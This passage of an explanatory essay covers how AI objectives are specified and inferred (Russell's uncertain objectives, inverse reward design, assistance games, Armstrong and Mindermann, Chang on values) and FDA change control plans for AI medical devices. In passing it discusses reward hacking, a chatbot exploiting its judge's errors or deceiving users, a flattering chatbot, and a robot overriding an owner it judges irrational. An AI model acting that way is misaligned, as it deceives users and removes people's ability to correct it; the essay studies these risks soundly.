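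Designers can make this kind of appraisal easier by recording more than the objective requires. For the robot arm, they could track everything within its reach, including objects unrelated to the drawers. They could not learn from the record which kinds of damage matter, but they could check it if someone later complained about a broken glass.

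## Treating the stated reward as evidence of what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) summarises the proposal from his book *Human Compatible*. In what Russell calls the standard model, designers specify an objective and the machine optimises it. If they leave something out, they get what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as King Midas did. Russell would have the machine pursue people's real objectives while remaining uncertain what these are. It would assign a probability to each of several candidate objectives and use what people do, say or write as evidence about which one is right.

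Under this kind of uncertainty, a machine can score higher by letting people correct it. Suppose a robot calculates that a plan is worth 5 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average. If the robot first waits for the owner, who knows which case it is and can switch the robot off if the plan is bad, the average rises to 0.6 × 5 = 3. A robot with a fixed objective that scores the plan at 5 would gain nothing by waiting.

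### Inferring the true reward from the written one

Russell and his colleagues applied this idea to the reward itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in all her tests, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

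Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward if it leads to behaviour she really values in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\;P(w)$$

Here w̃ is the set of weights in the reward Alice wrote, M̃ is the training environment, and w is a candidate for the weights she really wants. The vector φ̃ records what the robot encounters on average when it follows her written reward in training, such as the number of steps on dirt, so wᵀφ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is correct. The number β expresses how good a designer Alice is assumed to be. If it is zero, her reward carries no information. P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees her reward. Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential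 over all the rewards she could have written, so a candidate does not become more probable just because it gives every behaviour a high score.

Suppose the robot can cross the training field in six steps on dirt or four on grass. Alice writes a reward that sends it over the dirt, when her only alternative was one that sent it over the grass. The table compares three candidates for what she really wants, with β set to 1 and the candidates equally likely beforehand.

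| Cost per step (dirt, grass, lava) | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance she writes this reward | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 47% |
| 1, 2, 8 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 47% |
| 1, 1, 1 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 6% |

Alice's reward is good evidence that she dislikes grass, but it doesn't favor either of the first two candidates over the other. The same problem arose with the two designers who wrote the same reward for different aims. The robot cannot tell which candidate is correct, but it now gives some probability to both.

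### Planning for the worst candidate

The robot then meets a new map where the direct path has four steps of dirt and one of lava, and the detour has nine steps of dirt. Alice's written reward happens to treat lava like dirt, so a robot that follows it literally takes the direct path, for a total penalty of 5. A robot that averages over the candidate rewards expects a penalty of about 4.3 for the lava step and 8.3 for the whole path. That is still less than the detour's 9, so it also crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging is the same as planning with a single average reward, which discards the uncertainty.

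They therefore draw a sample of candidate weights from the probabilities above and choose the path ξ whose worst score is highest:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

At worst, the direct path costs 12 and the way round costs 9, so the robot goes round.

The researchers found that it was safer to take the worst candidate separately for each step than once for the whole path. With a separate choice at each step, the sample needs only one candidate that marks a given type of terrain as dangerous, whereas a single candidate for the whole path would have to be right about every terrain. The planning rule also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which path has the best worst case. The terrain the robot would have met in training worked best as the reference, and using it makes the robot fall back on familiar ground.

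In simulated grids with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava in the test, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. The method also reduced reward hacking in a test where two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings for some new cells. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors detected.

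A harder version gave the robot no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The method still worked well when the reward used those numbers directly. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did badly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference because it had to find a reward over the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

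In these experiments, the researchers chose the written rewards themselves or picked them at random, and no human designers took part. Their model also assumes that a designer's mistakes are independent, but a real designer may make the same mistake every time. The method works only if the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid things that are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold, along with dangers such as lava.

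A robot could instead ask the designer what she wants. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a system that proposes new environments to the designer, who writes a reward for each one. The system treats each reward as reliable only for its own environment and combines them all to estimate what she wants. Suppose the heating controller's makers had tested it only in small flats where the hallway and the living room were equally warm, so a target for either room would have worked. A controller that took this into account could ask the family which room they meant as soon as the two temperatures differed, provided the living room had a sensor.

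### Assistants that learn a goal while helping

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows the details of the goal. Earlier researchers had mostly studied games with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the video game Minecraft. The person builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see. They both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

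A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to do almost nothing, because the assistant's early guesses were usually wrong. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next move, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose what the assistant does. This assistant built 27 per cent of the house when working with a simulated person, while the best version of the standard method built 7 per cent. The simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

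Real participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that the assistant removed similar blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought was hard to apply to this game.

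The results depended on how the person was simulated. Simulated builders that chose nearly optimal moves finished about 96 per cent of the house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. The researchers matched real people more closely by combining planning with imitation of five people they had recorded. They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could teach it to stop the person from building.

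*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for a repeated version of the game. In each round, the person learns their current preference and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the reward. The algorithms guarantee a total reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows at most roughly with the number of rounds to the power of 3/4. Sixteen times as many rounds therefore allow about eight times the shortfall, or half as much per round. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

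In both studies, the assistant learned from true rewards. The Minecraft assistant trained on games scored against the real house plan, and the 2026 assistant sees the shared reward after every round. The studies therefore show that an assistant can work out a hidden goal when something already scores that goal correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots similarly, with a second language model judging whether the user's task was completed. They expect less deception, because fooling the user would not fool the judge. But the chatbot could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as happens with reward models.

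### One lunch and three explanations

To infer a goal from behaviour, an assistant needs to know how people fall short of their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an assistant cannot learn this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

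Suppose Nadia can have soup or salad for lunch and always takes soup.

| Explanation | Reward for soup | Reward for salad | How she chooses | What would please her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Soup |
| She always chooses worst | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Salad |
| She has no preferences | 0 | 0 | Takes soup whatever the rewards | Neither more than the other |

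All three explanations predict soup every day, so watching more lunches cannot show which is right. An observer can build three such explanations for any behaviour. The first assigns a reward of 1 to whatever Nadia does in each situation and 0 to everything else, which makes her perfectly rational. The second reverses the signs, and the third sets all the rewards to zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Their result differs from two more familiar problems. The first is that doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change her choices, but it doesn't change what would please her either. The second is that an observer may have seen a rational person in too few situations, and seeing her in more can help.

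The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that whatever an assistant does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function. If the rewards for soup and salad can range from −1 to 1, serving the wrong dish can give Nadia 2 less reward than serving the right one. An assistant that chooses by coin toss limits her average loss to 1, which is the lowest limit it can guarantee.

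### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. That program also has to produce Nadia's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three explanations in the table adds little more than a line or two of code to that behaviour program, so all three are among the simplest available.

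Reversing an explanation also adds little complexity. If planner p and reward R fit the behaviour, then so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that does for any reward what p would do for its opposite. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants most from what she most wants to avoid.

A sensible account of a real person is probably longer than these, because it has to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to include how much of each price was due to the digits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible account is longer, and they present this as a conjecture. The whole argument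 also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is a single character. The argument about reversal does not depend on the conjecture.

### Assumptions people share

People constantly judge one another's wishes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that designers can build these "normative assumptions" into a machine. Inverse reward design already includes one, that β is positive. If β and w both change sign in its formula, the exponential stays the same, so without this assumption Alice could be either a competent designer who dislikes grass or a perverse one who likes it.

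Examining how a decision-maker works internally can also help show what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent. She may want his money and believe his cards are probably weaker, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If she were a program, her code could show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from his manner, provided the variable names meant what they seemed to mean. With a human player, someone would have to interpret her brain in the same way.

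People share only some of their assumptions about behaviour and rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and other work in which people disagreed about which answer to a decision puzzle was rational. A designer may therefore build in assumptions that users would reject.

Another risk is that a machine will serve the inferred reward by taking decisions away from people. In the switch-off example, suppose the owner misjudges the plan with probability e. Waiting is then worth 3 − 5e, so the robot does better by going ahead without her if she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a machine could gain from overriding anyone who is not fully rational, and that their mathematics has no concept of self-determination that would count against doing so.

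### Whether a machine should judge ends

A machine that inferred people's preferences perfectly would still know only what they want. Wright and Sparks argue that it should also reason about what is worth wanting. A machine that pursued pointless ends efficiently would count as intelligent under the standard model, and under Russell's too if people wanted those ends. Wright and Sparks would call a machine intelligent only if it did what there was good reason to do. Russell recognises that what people want is not always good. Wright and Sparks agree with him that machines should be uncertain about ends, but find the role of uncertainty in his account ad hoc. They think responding to reasons would explain why a machine should be uncertain and what kind of uncertainty it needs.

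This dispute is partly about the word "intelligent", but it would also affect what machines do. Asked to build the shop's five cancellation screens, a machine on Russell's model would try to find out what the owner really wanted. Wright and Sparks's machine would also consider whether there was good reason to make cancelling difficult. That would require a standard for good reasons, and the regress argument applies to that standard too. If the owner disagreed and could overrule the machine, the final judgement would be hers, but if she couldn't overrule it, nobody could correct a mistake in its standard.

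In The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang sees an earlier mistake: learning algorithms are "systematically designed to achieve evaluative ends through non-evaluative criteria". For example, an algorithm meant to find the best candidate for a job, an evaluative end, might score CVs by their similarity to those of existing staff, a non-evaluative criterion that can mark people down for being different. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 talk in which Chang argued that no such proxy can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances. She also distinguished values from preferences, so on her view a machine could learn exactly what people prefer and still be misaligned. She recommends small, specialised systems that work mostly with evaluative facts.

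The hospital programme supports part of her case, because cost stopped tracking need when patients had unequal access to care. But a count of chronic illnesses, which is also a non-evaluative measure, did better, so such examples do not show that all proxies must fail. The machine also has to get evaluative facts from some source. If recruiters label candidates as good or poor, the system learns the recruiters' judgements, which may be wrong.

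### Choices that no score can settle

Chang's other objection concerns hard choices, such as whether to become a doctor or an architect. *Human in the Loop!* argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, in which case they are "on a par". If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the architect should make architecture the better choice, but often it doesn't. A numerical reward cannot represent parity, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Probabilities over several rewards cannot represent it either, because they express doubt about which option is better, whereas Chang claims that neither is.

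She thinks people may toss a coin when they are uncertain which option is better, but not in a hard choice. In a hard choice, a person can commit to one option, and the commitment itself gives them more reason to choose it. A machine might predict that commitment, but it cannot make it for them. Petersen thought some weights would have been better than others for Raiffa when he chose between Harvard and Columbia. If the two jobs were on a par, there may have been no better weights to find until Raiffa committed to one of the jobs.

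*The Parity Model*, from the Oxford Faculty of Law, explains that Chang's proposed system for recruitment would flag hard choices for people to decide. To do that, the system must recognise them. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents which optimise several objectives at once cannot identify options that lack a common measure, and that in many settings human oversight is not enough to fix this.

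Chang does not want to ban machines from making decisions, and she points out that algorithms already choose the news people see and affect who gets a mortgage. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and Franklin (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would have everyone with a stake negotiate the standards an AI system follows, because people's values differ. Sophie Bridgers, replying online for a group of authors, discusses an AI that drafts its own constitution (a written set of principles) from what people tell it about their values. She thinks people must ultimately decide whether the draft is reasonable, however capable the AI is, but that the AI could challenge criticisms that contradict each other.

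People can negotiate a bad standard, and those it harms may have no part in the negotiation. But no proof checker exists for judgements about what to aim for, so a machine that made them alone would be hard to correct. A machine can still help people judge better. The heating controller could work out how much the family would save at 17 degrees, and remind them that last winter they had wanted more money for food. The family would then decide whether the saving was worth wearing jumpers.

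## Medical-device rules that separate updates from changes of purpose

In the United States, a company that sells AI software for medical use can get permission in advance to keep improving it, but usually needs new permission to use it for something else. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the advance permission by authorising a predetermined change control plan. In it, the manufacturer states which changes it intends to make after the device goes on sale and how it will decide whether each one is good enough. The device's intended use, meaning its general purpose, has to stay the same.

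### The law and the current guidance

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its model often could therefore have to apply every few months. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets manufacturers make such changes without a new application if they follow a plan that the FDA has authorised along with the device. The FDA can attach conditions to a plan, such as performance requirements and a duty to give notice if the device does not work as intended.

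FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how the agency applies this law to AI. The FDA issued a new edition on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, and the FDA's page lists it as final. The new edition recommends the same three parts for a plan. It also has a flowchart and example scenarios, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The examples discussed here are all hypothetical and come from the 2024 edition.

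The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan would generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, and the FDA could have the device seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

By December 2024 the FDA had reviewed applications that contained these plans, mostly for devices that use machine learning. Regulators elsewhere may follow. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt such plans.

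### What goes into a plan

The *description of modifications* lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description should state how often updates will happen, whether every copy of the device will get the same update, and whether people or software will apply it. The FDA will consider devices that update themselves, though it suggests limiting how far they can change.

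The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four matters:

1. Data: how the manufacturer will collect new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
2. Retraining: which parts of the software may change, and what will trigger retraining.
3. Performance: which measures the manufacturer will use, and what results a new version must achieve.
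4. Updates: how the manufacturer will release the new version, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

The manufacturer compares each new version with the original device and the most recent version. If the new version misses its targets because of the change itself, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out.

The *impact assessment* compares the benefits of each change with its risks, including bias against some patients. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, as OpenAI suspected had happened with its flattering chatbot.

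### One device and three changes

One of the FDA's examples is software that examines chest X-rays of hospital patients who have feeding tubes. It flags images where the tube may be in the wrong place, so a radiologist can look at them first. Its manufacturer has designed and tested it for particular X-ray machines.

The manufacturer first wants to raise the software's sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes that it detects. The plan includes the current figure and the target. The manufacturer retrains the model on new images and tests it as the protocol requires. The new version reaches the target, so the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The change concerns the software's performance, and the FDA has already agreed to the standard for judging it.

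The manufacturer also wants the software to work with more X-ray machines. The plan covers this too, and tests show that the software performs equally well on images from the new machines. Hospitals would use it with different equipment but for the same purpose.

Finally, the manufacturer uses the same images to train the model to recognise pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The new function has the same sensitivity as the feeding-tube function and the same specificity, which is the share of patients without the problem whom the software correctly does not flag. The manufacturer still needs a new application.

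The FDA's stated reason is that the plan did not mention pneumothorax and that the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Including the change in the plan beforehand would probably not have helped. Section 515C requires the device to keep its intended use, and the FDA thinks a plan should generally also keep the *indications for use*, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. The FDA makes some exceptions, such as naming an additional device that the software can work with, but says most changes to the indications are hard to assess in advance.

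Equal accuracy is not enough, because a sensitivity of 90 per cent might be acceptable for one condition and dangerous for another that needs faster treatment. The images may also be unsuitable, because they come from patients with feeding tubes, who may differ from other patients with a collapsed lung.

The FDA's other examples show that a change can need a new application even when the purpose stays the same.

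| Device | The plan covers | A new application is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for unstable patients | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside an agreed margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed standard | Heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
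| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Higher sensitivity and specificity | An unplanned claim of better performance in some children |

A reference standard is the best available evidence of each patient's true condition, such as the agreed reading of several specialists. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer's aim has not changed and it planned the retraining, but it cannot use the standard named in its protocol. It therefore cannot change how it measures success and then approve the update itself.

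### Where to set the threshold

Choosing between sensitivity and specificity requires a judgement about harm. Suppose the feeding-tube software scores each X-ray and flags those above a threshold. Out of 10,000 X-rays, 200 show a misplaced tube.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misplaced tubes missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 90% | 90% | 20 | 980 |
| Lower threshold | 95% | 80% | 10 | 1,960 |

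The lower threshold catches ten more misplaced tubes but also raises 980 more false flags. A misplaced tube can send food into a patient's lungs, so a delay in finding it can be serious. Each false flag moves an X-ray up the queue, which makes other patients wait longer. The lower threshold is therefore better only if a missed tube does more than 98 times as much harm as a false flag.

If the score is an accurate probability *p* that the tube is in the wrong place, and a miss is *k* times as harmful as a false flag, the software should flag the image when

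$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

With *k* = 19 the threshold is 5 per cent, and with *k* = 99 it is 1 per cent. Training can make *p* more accurate, but people still have to choose *k*.

The manufacturer could also raise the model's sensitivity from 90 to 95 per cent by lowering the threshold, without the model learning anything. The FDA's short summary of the feeding-tube plan gives a target for sensitivity but none for specificity, though the agency says a real plan would need much more detail. It wants manufacturers to consider how they will check that a gain in sensitivity does not reduce specificity too much.

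The trade-off for the patient monitor goes in the other direction. Its manufacturer wants fewer false alarms and may accept a small loss of sensitivity to get them. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the monitor detects 95 per cent of dangerous episodes and the margin allows a drop of two percentage points. In a hospital with 1,000 such episodes, the new version could miss 20 more. Accepting that loss might be worthwhile if nurses respond faster when fewer alarms are false, but it is a decision about patients' safety.

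The manufacturer compares each version with the original monitor, so losses cannot build up beyond the margin. If it compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could each lose two points and reduce sensitivity to 85 per cent.

### What the separation achieves and misses

The manufacturer has to state the device's purpose and the test for each change before it sees the results, and someone outside the company has to agree. But under OpenAI's revised launch process, the company still decides whether a model is ready. The pneumothorax example also shows that a manufacturer needs more than a good score before it may put a model to a new use.

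The FDA also reviews some judgements about harm. It suggests that manufacturers explain the clinical considerations behind their targets, so the patient monitor's margin should be reviewed as a clinical judgement as well as a technical detail. But that review happens before the device changes, and the right balance of harms may shift later. If a hospital loses half its radiologists, false flags do more harm even though the software and its intended use haven't changed.

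A change in what a model optimises can also count as an ordinary update. The FDA lists loss functions among the parts that a manufacturer may plan to change. A plan could therefore allow the manufacturer to penalise missed tubes more heavily in training, provided it described the change, gave its reasons and tested the result. The FDA is more concerned with how the device affects patients than with which part of the program changed. That is reasonable for safety, but it doesn't separate changes to a model from changes to its objective.

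A plan also cannot make up for a poor reference standard. Retrained software could meet every target and still fail patients if the standard were as weak a proxy as cost was for need in the hospital programme. The FDA wants to know whether the standard is the best available, and whether it tends to make the same errors as the software. If the radiologists who label the test images overlook the same misplaced tubes as the software, the test will count those misses as correct answers. To check for shared errors, a manufacturer needs evidence from another source, such as a second type of scan.

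Users can change a device's purpose too. Suppose radiologists grow so used to the feeding-tube software that they barely look at the X-rays it doesn't flag. In practice, the software would determine which images get a proper reading, even though the manufacturer had changed nothing. Monitoring after sale might reveal this, but the plan's rules for updates would not apply.

### Reviewing the objective and the measurements

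*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes a document that begins with what a learning system optimises. The system's designers would record the objective, their reasons for choosing it and the effects they expect, then revise the document as the system and its effects change. For the feeding-tube software, the designers might record that they treated a missed tube as 99 times as bad as a false flag. A hospital that had lost radiologists could then see which assumption to question.

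An FDA plan could contain the same reasoning, but its main purpose is to settle which changes the manufacturer may make. A Reward Report is meant to prompt designers to reconsider the objective even when nobody has planned a change. However, no law requires a company to write a Reward Report, whereas the FDA can refuse to authorise a plan.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for several systems, including Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot and the game-playing program MuZero. The samples suggest that the format suits very different systems. Because they are only illustrations, they do not show that keeping such a report would lead a company to change a bad objective.

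A 2026 proposal by Gasser and co-authors would put measurement systems under continuing review. For a medical device, that could mean regularly checking the reference standard against patient outcomes, whether or not the manufacturer wanted to update the model. The FDA's guidance partly covers this with monitoring questions, such as how the manufacturer will track misdiagnoses and whether it can return the device to an earlier version. Those questions mostly concern whether the device still performs well, so a separate review of the measurements would still be useful.

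### Devices whose purpose is harder to pin down

The separation between updates and changes of purpose works best when a device has a narrow function, such as flagging feeding tubes. Generative AI can accept almost any request and produce many kinds of answer. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency thinks such devices can be harder to confine to their intended use.

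In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two systems that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This status can speed up development and review but does not permit a company to sell the device. After an update, a system that drafts whole reports might begin to mention a condition that nobody had set out to add. The manufacturer of the feeding-tube software, by contrast, had to train a separate function.

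The FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors train and qualify, with tests of clinical knowledge and behaviour followed by evidence from realistic use. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the FDA's discussion paper also covers how to weigh sending too many patients for urgent care against sending too few when setting thresholds.

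None of this is policy yet. Comments on the paper were due by 19 October 2026, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current expectations for manufacturers. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA's priorities for its 2027 financial year include drafting guidance on generative AI and finalising its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had also listed guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general to be finalised.

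The discussion paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and relying more on monitoring afterwards. Patients might then get useful devices sooner, but a device could gradually take on a new use before anyone had reviewed whether that use was safe.
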